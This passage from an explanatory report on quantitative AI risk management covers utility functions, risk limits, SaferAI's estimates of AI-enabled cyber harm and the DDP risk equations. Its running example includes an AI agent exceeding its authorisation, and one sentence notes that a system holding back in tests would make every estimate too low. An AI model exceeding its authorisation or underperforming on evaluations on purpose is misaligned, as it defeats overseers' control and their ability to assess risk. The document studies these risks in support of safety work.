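Another option is to keep the objectives and change the formula. Keeney's multiplicative form has one additional number, K, for the interaction between objectives. For losses it can be written as

1 + K × loss = (1 + Kk₁x₁)(1 + Kk₂x₂) … (1 + Kkₙxₙ)

Here k₁ is the cost of losing the first objective alone, from the question about p, and the other constants work in the same way. Since losing everything must cost 1, K has to satisfy

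1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ)

Zero always solves this equation, and *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) cites Keeney and Raiffa's proof that it has at most one other solution.

In the case above, both constants are 0.3:

- 1 + K = (1 + 0.3K)² = 1 + 0.6K + 0.09K²
- Subtracting 1 and 0.6K from both sides gives 0.4K = 0.09K².
- Dividing by 0.09K gives K = 4.44.

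The formula then simplifies to

loss = 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂

The loss is 0.3 if one objective is lost and 1 if both are. An even chance of losing both or neither therefore has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the other gamble, so the model now ranks the two correctly.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, explains how the constants determine K. If they sum to 1, the function is additive. If they sum to less than 1, K is positive, and if they sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0. His formula is for utility, where higher is better, so an analyst using it for losses needs to be careful about signs. On a utility scale, keeping one of the two objectives in the example is worth 0.7, so the constants sum to 1.4 and K is −0.82, although the preferences are the same as on the loss scale.

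Keeney gives conditions under which preferences over three or more objectives are either additive or multiplicative. For some objective, such as A, the trade-off between A and each other objective must not depend on the rest. Attitudes to gambles on A alone must also not depend on the levels of the other objectives, which he calls utility independence. A single question can then settle which form applies. The number of assumptions equals the number of objectives, and each involves only two objectives or gambles over one. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* presents the theory and sketches an application to a six-objective problem about Mexico City's airport.

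The developer could use the form as follows. Suppose its team says that losing A alone is as bad as a 30% chance of losing everything, and gives 18% for B and 12% for C. These are in the same proportions as the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but sum to only 0.6, and the equation gives K = 3.05. The losses if each risk occurs are then:

| Outcome | Additive loss | Multiplicative loss |
|---|---|---|
| R1: help to a malicious user | 0.36 | 0.24 |
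| R2: agent exceeds its authorisation | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| R3: data leak | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| All three objectives lost completely | 1 | 1 |

R2 moves slightly closer to R1 because it damages all three objectives, but the order of the risks doesn't change. The models differ more on a complete catastrophe, which is 2.8 times as bad as R1 in the additive model and 4.2 times as bad in the multiplicative one. For this developer, the choice of formula would matter mainly if several risks could occur in the same year or a single risk could destroy everything.

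People can answer the questions, though Keeney gives limited evidence for this. He assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and whose two objectives were to avoid shortages and expired blood. Utility independence held, and he judged the resulting function a reasonably good representation of her preferences. He also describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The pilots then chose one situation from each of 40 pairs, and Yntema and Klem found that a more general formula matched these choices satisfactorily. Nobody checked the functions in either study against the results of real decisions.

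The multiplicative form needs the same number of constants as the additive one, but a single constant, K, governs every interaction. If losses to A and B make each other worse while losses to B and C overlap, no value of K can represent both. The multilinear form can, because it has a separate constant for every combination of objectives. But as *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) points out, the number of constants then grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Three objectives need seven constants, and the 32 objectives in the largest DDP model that Gay and colleagues used would need more than four billion.

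A product term such as x₁x₂ also requires more information about probabilities. For a weighted sum, the analyst needs only the average loss to each objective. With the product term, the analyst also needs to know how often large losses to both objectives coincide, which depends on whether the risks share causes. This frequency may be harder to estimate than the constants.

Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for about four or more objectives. He adds that they may be good approximations even when their conditions don't hold exactly, and that an analyst can use different functions for different ranges of outcomes. This suggests that a developer could add the losses from ordinary incidents and treat combined disasters separately. *Nonadditive Multiattribute Utility Functions for Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Liesiö and Vilkkumaa, 2021) covers non-additive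 functions for choosing whole portfolios, as a developer must also do.

### Limits that no gain may offset

A developer can also set a hard limit on the probability of some outcomes. It might require the chance of losing both A and B in the first year to be below 1%, discard every portfolio that fails, and use a weighted sum to choose among the rest. Saving money or improving privacy could then not make up for exceeding the limit.

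The limit has to apply to the joint loss. One team set a separate limit for each requirement of a medical AI system, but such limits wouldn't distinguish the two gambles in the lottery test, because each objective has a 50% chance of being lost in either gamble. Both gambles would fail a 40% limit on the chance of losing each objective and pass a 60% limit.

A limit on the risk of misuse works better than a very large weight because it leaves the other trade-offs intact. If the developer instead raised A's weight to 0.98 to express that misuse is unacceptable, B and C would hardly affect the choice, even between portfolios with almost the same risk of misuse.

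However, a limit can separate portfolios that are nearly identical. With a limit of 1%, a portfolio with an estimated chance of 1.01% fails however good it is in other respects, while one at 0.99% passes, and the estimates are rarely precise enough to tell these apart. Reductions below the limit also count for nothing. The developer may find that no affordable portfolio meets the limit, which a weighted sum alone would not reveal. In that case, the developer needs a larger budget or a less capable product, or shouldn't release at all.

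Analysts can combine limits with trade-offs. In *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest*, Keeney and Nair used a series of screening models to narrow a region covering Washington and parts of Oregon and Idaho to nine sites. They then compared the nine on six objectives, including human health and safety. Safety was therefore still traded off against other objectives among the sites that passed the screening.

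### Whether safety may be traded at all

The developer has 9 units to spend and the four mitigations cost 18, so whatever it buys, it leaves some harm that it could have prevented. It is therefore trading safety against money, even if it agrees with people who refuse to set any exchange rate between the two. Without a rate, it may spend heavily to protect one person from harm by one product while neglecting a cheap way to protect ten from another. Moving the money would then protect more people at no extra cost.

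Giving safety strict priority over everything else also has consequences that few people would accept. If preventing misuse always came first, a mitigation that saved one person from misuse would rank above one that kept 100,000 people's data private. A ban on any chance of serious misuse would rule out releasing any useful agent, because the chance is never zero. Whoever sets the limit at 1% instead has chosen it over 0.1%, presumably because the stricter limit would have meant giving up too much of something else.

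Defenders of limits can reply that a sum doesn't show who gains and who loses. The victims of misuse may never have used the product, so they gain nothing from a lower price or a more capable agent, and they never agreed to the exchange. In everyday life, people generally may not put others in serious danger for their own benefit, even when the benefit is larger. On this view, the weights can be used to allocate losses that the developer and its customers have accepted, but not to decide how much danger strangers should bear.

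There is also a practical argument for a published limit on risk. The likelihoods and weights are rough, and they often come from an organisation that wants to release its product. If a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, a few small adjustments to the estimates may be enough to justify the release. A published limit is harder to change quietly. Staff can still understate the risk to get under it, but they can no longer argue that the benefits justify exceeding it.

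Someone had to choose the 1% limit, but that doesn't mean it should be negotiable in every case. People can weigh competing losses when they set a rule and still have good reason to follow it afterwards. They can set it before they know which product it will constrain, and they can include representatives of those who would be harmed. The argument for allowing trade-offs is most convincing for frequent, moderate and reversible losses, where people have some experience of what they would give up. It is weakest for disasters that harm several objectives at once, because additive scores are least reliable there and nobody has much basis for setting a rate of exchange between objectives.

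A sensible approach is therefore to limit severe and combined losses and make trade-offs within those limits. The developer should also run the selection with and without each limit and publish the difference. If the limit on losing both A and B rules out a portfolio that would have kept another 50,000 people's data private, the people who set it should know that before they renew it.

The limit should cover everything the organisation releases, taken together. If ten products each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%, even though every product meets its own limit.

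## Estimating how likely and how harmful each risk is

In the running example, R1 (help to a malicious user) has a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.6 on objective A. The developer can't look these numbers up, because nobody has used the agent yet. Few people have a good sense of the yearly chance that a new product will help a criminal, so an expert would probably find it hard to give the numbers directly. It is easier to estimate how many people might try, how often, how far they would get, and how much harm each success would do.

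### Splitting a risk into factors

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, built a method around those questions. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, its researchers estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The probability of success is itself a product, since an attack usually has several steps that must all work. For R1, the developer might enter these invented figures:

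| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Users who try to misuse the agent in a year | 20 |
| Attempts per user | 5 |
| Probability that the agent gives usable help | 0.2 |
| Probability that the user then builds a working attack | 0.1 |
| Probability that the attack gets past the victims' defences | 0.25 |
| Victims per successful attack | 480 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.005, so one attempt in 200 succeeds. With 100 attempts, the developer should expect 0.5 successful attacks and 240 victims in the year.

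The tables in the running example use a likelihood and an impact instead of a yearly total. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.4. A year with any success then has 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 successes on average. At 480 victims per successful attack, the impact is 600 victims, which is 0.6 of A's range. Entering 480 as the impact instead would understate the expected harm by a fifth.

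The split also shows which factor each mitigation would affect. For example, a classifier lowers the 0.2, while closing abusive accounts lowers the number of attempts. R2 has no attacker, so the developer would instead count the agent's tasks and estimate the share in which it exceeds its authorisation.

### The six steps

SaferAI's full method runs as follows.

1. The analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity their categories allowed 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones and favour those with a history.
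2. They break each scenario into the four factors and the attack into steps.
3. They estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI. Past incident rates and case studies supply most of the numbers, and an expert reviews them.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers compare systems.
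5. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The change from the baseline is called uplift.
6. They combine the answers by computer simulation into a range for the total yearly harm.

The fourth and fifth steps mean that analysts don't need a new round of interviews for every new AI system. Once experts have judged what attackers could do with a system that solves a given task, an analyst can estimate a new system's risk from its benchmark score. The baseline separates the harm a product would add from the harm criminals would have done without it. An agent that misbehaves on its own, as in R2, has no such baseline.

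### How far to split

A broad question makes an expert weigh several things at once, which tends to make the answer worse. Narrow questions are easier to answer and match benchmarks better, because benchmarks mostly test narrow skills. Answers to narrow questions also show which step holds attackers back.

But splitting a question has drawbacks beyond the extra interviews. An expert who is asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on how often such groups succeed, whatever route they use. If the analyst asks about each route separately, the estimate omits any route the analyst didn't list. Experts answering narrow questions may also picture different attacks, so that the product of their answers describes an attack none of them had in mind.

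SaferAI's researchers therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. They leave out steps that an attack can succeed without, and steps that would fail only for a reason already counted elsewhere. If there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds, they keep it whole. In R1, if the developer had figures for how often attacks get past companies' defences, it would gain little from estimating email filters and antivirus software separately.

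Splitting a risk into more factors also creates more chances to overlook a dependence. Five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45, yet most current models assume no correlation (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

Suppose half of R1's users are skilled, with a 0.18 chance of building a working attack and a 0.45 chance of getting it past the defences. For the other half, the chances are 0.02 and 0.05. The averages are 0.1 and 0.25, as in the table, and multiply to 0.025. But the chance of succeeding at both steps is 0.081 for a skilled user and 0.001 for an unskilled one. These average 0.041, so the table would understate the risk by more than a third.

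SaferAI avoids this problem by asking how likely each step is given that the previous one succeeded. Most people who have built a working attack are skilled, so the right answer to the last question would be 0.41 instead of 0.25.

### Asking experts for ranges

For the interviews, SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and learn of each other's views in between. Each expert first studies the material and answers alone, with written reasons. The group then meets to discuss the answers, especially those that differ most. Afterwards everyone answers again in private, without having to change their mind or agree with the group, and the analyst combines these second answers.

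For each factor, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. If two experts both put the chance that the agent gives usable help between 0.1 and 0.4, one with 60% confidence and the other with 90%, the analyst fits a wider probability distribution to the first expert's answers.

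The width of the range for the chance of usable help matters because R1's likelihood falls from 0.4 to 0.22 if that chance is 0.1 and rises to 0.63 if it is 0.4. A table that lists only the 0.4 likelihood omits this range.

Ranges are useful only if the people giving them can judge their own uncertainty. Someone is well calibrated if the ranges they are 80% sure of contain the truth about 80% of the time. Malware specialists may never have practised this, so SaferAI gives them short calibration exercises and has experienced forecasters question their reasoning. The exercises can use questions with known answers, but the questions about risk don't have answers yet, so nobody can score the final estimates in the same way.

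The process is also slow. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field, and there are few of them.

### What the method found for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to estimate uplift, but only for one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. Each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Language models estimated the uplift in the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked their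 figures for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, the baseline is 10 gangs × 200 attempts each × a 6.4% chance of success × about $0.8 million per success, or about $102 million a year. The chance of success is only 6.4% even though several steps usually work, such as collecting the data (90%) and the final encryption (80%).

The harm per attack consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. That average is a $106,000 payment from one survey multiplied by the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey.

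They also checked what the baseline implied. Each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs. If all such criminals earned about that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. These checks are rough, but they would probably reveal a tenfold error.

The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

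With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for phishing. Expected harm was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, the language models' estimate of the most likely yearly recovery costs rose from $77 million with the 2025 systems to $155 million with the hypothetical one. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

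The uncertainty was very large. For the same scenario with 2025 AI, the simulation gave a 90% probability that total yearly harm would be between $9 million and $1.7 billion, roughly a 200-fold range.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The explanation in the language models' output was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the drop to the width of the ranges. On the curve they fitted to quantities, the mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. A factor with a most likely value of 10 and limits of 5 and 100 has a mean of about 24. If a second estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. The language models' ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, so part of the reduction comes from the change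 of estimator rather than from any effect of AI.

Some of the human experts expected AI to bring new gangs into the ransomware business. Others replied that the main barrier is gaining the trust of established groups, not technical skill, and that one group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. From this discussion, a reader who disagrees with the estimated number of gangs can see which claim to dispute.

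The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they probably should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the experts took disagreement seriously, because the whole group could be wrong.

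### Language models as estimators

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of an expert panel, giving it five invented expert profiles. One profile was of someone who leads a team that companies hire to attack their own systems. The model made one set of estimates for each profile, because a second round had not improved the estimates in early trials.

In the ransomware scenario, where the two panels can be compared, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The panels agreed much less on quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, where the models' figures were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together, so halving the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the harm per success reduces the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts estimated an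 increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the models did.

The five profiles also agreed with each other more than the humans did. The agreement may be real, or it may only be because one model wrote all five answers. The estimated uplift was sometimes lower for a harder task than for an easier one, which makes little sense because, under the instructions, the attacker's AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

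Other checks were more encouraging. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that uplift estimates based on the two benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when both described the same AI system, although consistent estimates can still be wrong. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate such panels before relying on them, and cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's.

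For now, a developer could reasonably use language models to draft probabilities and have its few experts estimate the quantities. The results for the other eight cyber scenarios deserve less confidence than the ransomware estimates because no human panel has made its own estimates for those scenarios.

### A test with falsified estimates

An expert who reviews a finished model may simply accept the numbers in it. SaferAI tested this on one of its reviewers by changing three of the 12 probabilities the reviewer had to check and rewriting the reasons to match.

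| Step | Original | Falsified | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three altered values in the right direction, and the researchers concluded that the review worked as planned. The evidence is weak because they tested only one person on three values and had warned him that some might be false, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't be told. The published record includes only his comments on the altered steps, so it doesn't show how many sound estimates he would also have rejected.

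The test illustrates why reviewers should see each step. If he had missed all three changes, the overall chance of success would have come out 39% too low, because the errors partly cancel. If he had caught only the third, the overall chance would have come out at more than twice the original. Someone who saw only the overall figure could easily accept either result.

### What the estimates cannot show

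There are few incidents to check the estimates against, because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often conceal attacks. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident, and that sources differ widely on the damage. As AI becomes a normal part of criminals' work, researchers will also lose the baseline of how well criminals do without it.

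Researchers can run uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before such studies begin, and the results would then properly test those predictions. But nobody can run a realistic uplift study with a state's best hackers, or with AI systems that don't exist yet.

Benchmarks are an indirect guide to harm because they indicate whether a system has a skill, not how often criminals will use it or how much damage will follow. The cyber study had no suitable benchmark for some factors. For example, it linked success in ransom negotiations to Cybench, on the grounds that the benchmark includes cryptography and good encryption may help the attacker's position.

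The method also assumes that a system able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The researchers treated the agent with the best BountyBench result available to them as able to solve the first 14 of 47 tasks, though the tasks it had solved were those they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. If a system does worse in tests than it could, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it held back, every estimate based on its score will be too low.

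Benchmarks also saturate when the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. SaferAI requires indicators that leave room for higher scores, as Cybench did when the study began. But GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted in autumn 2025. At that pace, Cybench probably has little room left by late 2026. The best agent in the BountyBench study scored only 12.5%, but the researchers already suspected that the benchmark's public ranking lagged behind newer systems.

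Once a benchmark saturates, the estimated risk stops rising even if new systems are more capable. The analyst then has to find a harder benchmark and interview the experts again. Jackson and colleagues welcome the move towards more open-ended tests, such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute.

The cyber study also assumes that attackers can use AI without any safeguards and that defences stay as they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a newer model of AI-enabled cyber harm, likewise assumes that defenders gain no benefit from AI, and it uses a placeholder for the success rate of the most skilled intrusions. It suggests that the incident reports required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 could provide better figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how factors affect each other.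 These can include defences, but they too depend on expert judgement where data are sparse.

Finally, the ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack. If most attacks hurt dozens of people and one in a thousand hurts a million, the rare attack accounts for most of the average harm, and experts are likely to underrate it. SaferAI's researchers recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

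### The dispute over false precision

Critics can object that a figure like $102 million implies far more knowledge than anyone has. It combines estimates of the number of gangs and the number of attempts with a ransom pieced together from two surveys. When the model includes AI, the uncertainty spans a factor of 200, but people tend to repeat the figure without the range. An organisation that has already decided to release its product could also use such a figure to make the decision look scientific.

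SaferAI replies that verbal estimates are worse because nobody can show them to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly totals hardly change, the analysts know they must revise it. If they had predicted that damage would rise "significantly", they could defend the prediction after almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. When two people both call an attack "likely", one might mean 55% and the other 90%.

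Numerical estimates are hard to correct for now, because correcting them requires reliable records for comparison, and almost any outcome would fall within a range whose upper end is 200 times its lower end. But the estimates can already show where experts disagree. In the ransomware scenario, the experts differed far more about quantities than about probabilities, so further research should probably start with the quantities.

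A developer that buys one mitigation instead of another has already judged how likely the risks are, even if it refuses to state a likelihood. The same is true of exchange rates between objectives.

A compromise is to use broad bands. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that reports risk in bands and records the underlying assumptions. Bands suit a first survey of many risks, but they may be too coarse for choosing mitigations. For example, a band that covers a factor of ten could hold R1, R2 and R3, which have likelihoods of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3.

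It is better to keep each estimate with its range and to rely more on comparisons between risks than on totals. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results can help rank risks. The ranking stays the same if the experts overrate every risk by the same factor, but it may change if they misjudge only misuse.

With the weights in the running example, R1 contributes 0.144 to expected loss and R2 contributes 0.155. R1's expected harm is proportional to the chance that the agent gives usable help, so a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for that chance alone moves R1's contribution from 0.07 to 0.29. The developer therefore has no good reason to treat R2 as the larger risk.

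## Combining the risks into one figure

The developer now has a weight for each objective and, for each risk, a likelihood and a set of impacts. DDP combines these into one expected loss with three equations.

### The DDP equations

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pⱼ | Initial likelihood of risk j |
| eᵢⱼ | Effectiveness of mitigation i against risk j |
| qⱼ | Likelihood of risk j that remains after the chosen mitigations |
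| dⱼₖ | Impact of risk j on objective k |
| xₖ | Expected fraction of objective k lost |
| wₖ | Weight of objective k |

1. The remaining likelihood of each risk is qⱼ = pⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − eᵢⱼ), where ∏ᵢ means multiplying over all the chosen mitigations. With no mitigations, qⱼ equals pⱼ.
2. The loss to each objective is xₖ = min(1, Σⱼ qⱼdⱼₖ). This adds up likelihood times impact over all risks and caps the result at 1.
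3. The expected loss is Σₖ wₖxₖ, the weighted sum over all objectives.

For example, R2 (agent exceeds its authorisation) has an initial likelihood of 0.5. The restricted environment removes 60% of it, which leaves 0.2. Adding action monitoring removes 50% of the remainder, which leaves 0.1, provided the two measures don't tend to miss the same incidents.

Gay and colleagues present these equations as program code. Their code calculates how much of each objective remains after losses, so each objective's "attainment" is its weight times (1 − xₖ). If the weights sum to 1, total attainment is 1 minus the expected loss.

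The first equation applies every reduction to likelihood, even for measures that only limit the damage, such as backups. The expected loss is the same, but the model understates how often incidents happen and overstates how bad each one is.

### The running example without mitigations

Each cell below is likelihood × impact × weight. For example, R1's contribution through A is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.120.

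| Risk | A: misuse | B: systems | C: privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: help to a malicious user | 0.120 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.144 |
| R2: agent exceeds its authorisation | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.155 |
| R3: data leak | 0 | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Total | 0.145 | 0.123 | 0.082 | 0.350 |

With one victim of misuse adding 0.0005, an expected loss of 0.350 is as bad as 700 victims.

DDP reports totals by risk and by objective, as Cornford and colleagues describe. The developer can use the risk totals to see where a reduction would help most, and the objective totals to see what is most exposed. Before weighting, B and C each have an expected loss of 41%, compared with 29% for A, but A contributes the most to the total because its weight is 0.5. A customer who cares mainly about privacy would therefore learn more from C's 41% loss than from its weighted contribution of 0.082.

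### When two risks damage the same thing

Adding the damage from different risks assumes that the damage never overlaps. This is reasonable for A, because the 600 people R1 would hurt are probably different from the 100 people R2 would hurt.

It is less reasonable for C. R2 exposes 40,000 people's data and R3 exposes 70,000 people's, a total of 110,000. If the developer's customers hold data on only 100,000 people, at least 10,000 people must be in both groups.

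The cap in the second equation prevents an objective's loss from exceeding 100%, which would make its attainment negative. In the small model that Gay and colleagues publish, every risk starts with a likelihood of 1. If a team fills in its tables that way, just a few serious risks can push the sum past the cap.

However, DDP caps the average loss rather than the loss in each year when risks overlap. C's average loss is 0.41, so the cap has no effect, even though the summed loss exceeds 1 in any year when R2 and R3 both occur. If R2 and R3 are independent, that happens in 15% of years. Capping the loss in those years would lower C's average to 0.395.

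The cap also hides differences between very bad situations. Suppose 20 risks each have a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.2 on the same objective. The products of likelihood and impact sum to 2, which the cap reduces to 1. Eliminating one risk lowers the sum to 1.9, but the capped loss is still 1. A search for good mitigations can therefore overlook one that reduces risk.

An alternative is to multiply the fractions that survive:

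xₖ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − qⱼdⱼₖ)

Here each risk destroys a fraction of whatever the others have left. If R2 and R3 both occur, C keeps 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and loses 0.82. That would be right if each leak exposed a random selection of the same 100,000 people. The loss cannot exceed 1, so this formula doesn't need a cap. For the 20 risks it gives a loss of 0.878, and eliminating one reduces it to 0.865.

For the running example, the formula gives losses of 0.278 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.368 for C. The weighted total is 0.325, or 7% less than the sum.

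Multiplying gives the correct average only if the risks are independent. Unlike adding, it also doesn't give each risk a fixed share of the total, because the harm R3 adds depends on how much R2 has already done. The developer could add risks that affect different people and multiply those that threaten the same records or systems. The choice matters little with three risks but could matter a great deal with 70.

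A related error is to count the same incident twice in the total. If a malicious user makes the agent exceed its authorisation, the developer has to decide whether the incident belongs under R1 or R2.

### Risks that occur together

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the quantities depend on each other. The uncapped total of 0.350 is therefore the same whether the three risks always occur in different years or tend to occur together, but the chance of a very large loss differs between the two cases.

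Suppose there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the agent's safety training, becomes widely known during the year. All three risks are then more likely:

| Risk | Likelihood with the jailbreak | Likelihood without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| R2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| R3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall likelihoods match those in the running example, so the DDP tables look exactly as before. The distribution of losses is different:

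| | Independent risks | Risks that share the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Chance of no incident | 21% | 34% |
| Chance that R1 and R2 both occur | 20% | 29% |
| Chance that all three occur | 6% | 14% |

The shared cause makes quiet years more common and more than doubles the chance of the worst year, when losses total 0.84. The developer could not detect either change from the expected loss.

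As incidents coincide more often, the expected loss stays the same only if their damage adds. If the risks damage the same records, a second incident destroys less, so the expected loss falls. It rises if the losses make each other worse, as in the lottery test.

### Bayesian networks

The jailbreak example is a small Bayesian network with four nodes and an arrow from the jailbreak to each risk. Each risk has a table of its likelihood with and without the jailbreak. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends such networks because they make the assumptions about dependence visible, so others can check them.

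A network also lets analysts update the probabilities when they learn that a risk has occurred. If R2 occurs, the estimated chance that a jailbreak is circulating rises from 50% to 80%, and the estimated chance of R1 in the same year rises from 40% to 58%. The DDP tables would leave the estimate for R1 at 40%.

Networks can represent failures that do harm only in combination. If a customer loses data only when both the main server and the backup fail, it is wrong to enter the two failures as separate risks with separate impacts, because neither does the damage alone. DDP's developers encountered this limit early. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a program by Feather, Cornford and others that joined DDP to probabilistic risk assessment, so that a plan could account for the system's logical structure as well as the list of risks.

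But a network needs many more estimates. The developer needed three likelihoods before and now needs seven numbers, including the chance of the jailbreak. Touzet and colleagues also warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to validate. If the analyst knows that two risks tend to coincide but not why, a copula may be more suitable. This function combines separate probability distributions into a joint one without any claim about causes. Choosing the right copula is also hard, especially for rare events that have never happened together.

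### Simulation and measures of the worst cases

With three risks there are only eight combinations, and the developer can work out the probability of each by hand. With 70 there are more than 10²¹. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out thousands of imaginary years. For the running example, each year would go as follows:

1. The computer decides at random whether the jailbreak circulates, with a probability of 0.5.
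2. It decides whether each risk occurs, using the likelihoods that apply.
3. It adds up the weighted losses, capping or multiplying where damage overlaps.

After 100,000 repetitions, the average loss is close to the expected loss, and the share of years with losses above a given size estimates the chance of exceeding it. A loss exceedance curve plots this chance for every size of loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends comparing the curve with the organisation's tolerance for losses. For instance, the organisation might accept a 50% chance of losing more than 0.3 but only a 5% chance of losing more than 0.8. The developer would then exceed the 5% limit even if its risks were independent, because all three would occur together in 6% of years.

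A single curve still mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The likelihoods are uncertain, and even if they were known exactly, nobody could predict which incidents will happen next year. Touzet and colleagues describe a scale by Paté-Cornell (1996) that runs from level 0, where analysts have only identified a hazard, to level 5. A point estimate such as 0.350 is at level 3, one risk curve is at level 4, and a family of curves is at level 5. The developer could produce a family by running the simulation several times, using a different likelihood for R1 between 0.22 and 0.63 each time. If the curves are far apart, better estimates would be worth paying for.

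A tail measure summarises the worst part of the curve in one number. Value at risk at the 95% level is the loss that the organisation will exceed in at most 5% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst years, such as the worst 10%. In the running example, the average over the worst 10% is 0.77 if the risks are independent and 0.84 if they share the jailbreak.

An organisation that adds up the values at risk of its products can understate their combined value at risk. Suppose each of two independent products has a 4% chance of a loss of 1 and otherwise loses nothing. At the 95% level, the value at risk of each is 0, because 4% is below the 5% cut-off. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, which is above the cut-off, so their combined value at risk is 1.

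Krisper lists the conditions that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 for a sensible measure of risk. One of them, subadditivity, requires that the risk of a combination never exceed the sum of the separate risks. Value at risk violates this condition in this case, but expected shortfall over the worst 5% of years satisfies it. The expected shortfall is 0.8 for each product and 1.03 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 1.6. Expected shortfall also increases if the worst loss gets larger, while value at risk may not change.

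Tail measures are most sensitive to the assumed dependence between risks. The developer knows less about this than about any other input, and few experts can judge it with confidence. Stating a judgement about dependence is still better than assuming independence without saying so. The developer should probably report the expected loss alongside the expected shortfall, and show the shortfall under at least two assumptions about dependence.

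### Scores and coloured matrices

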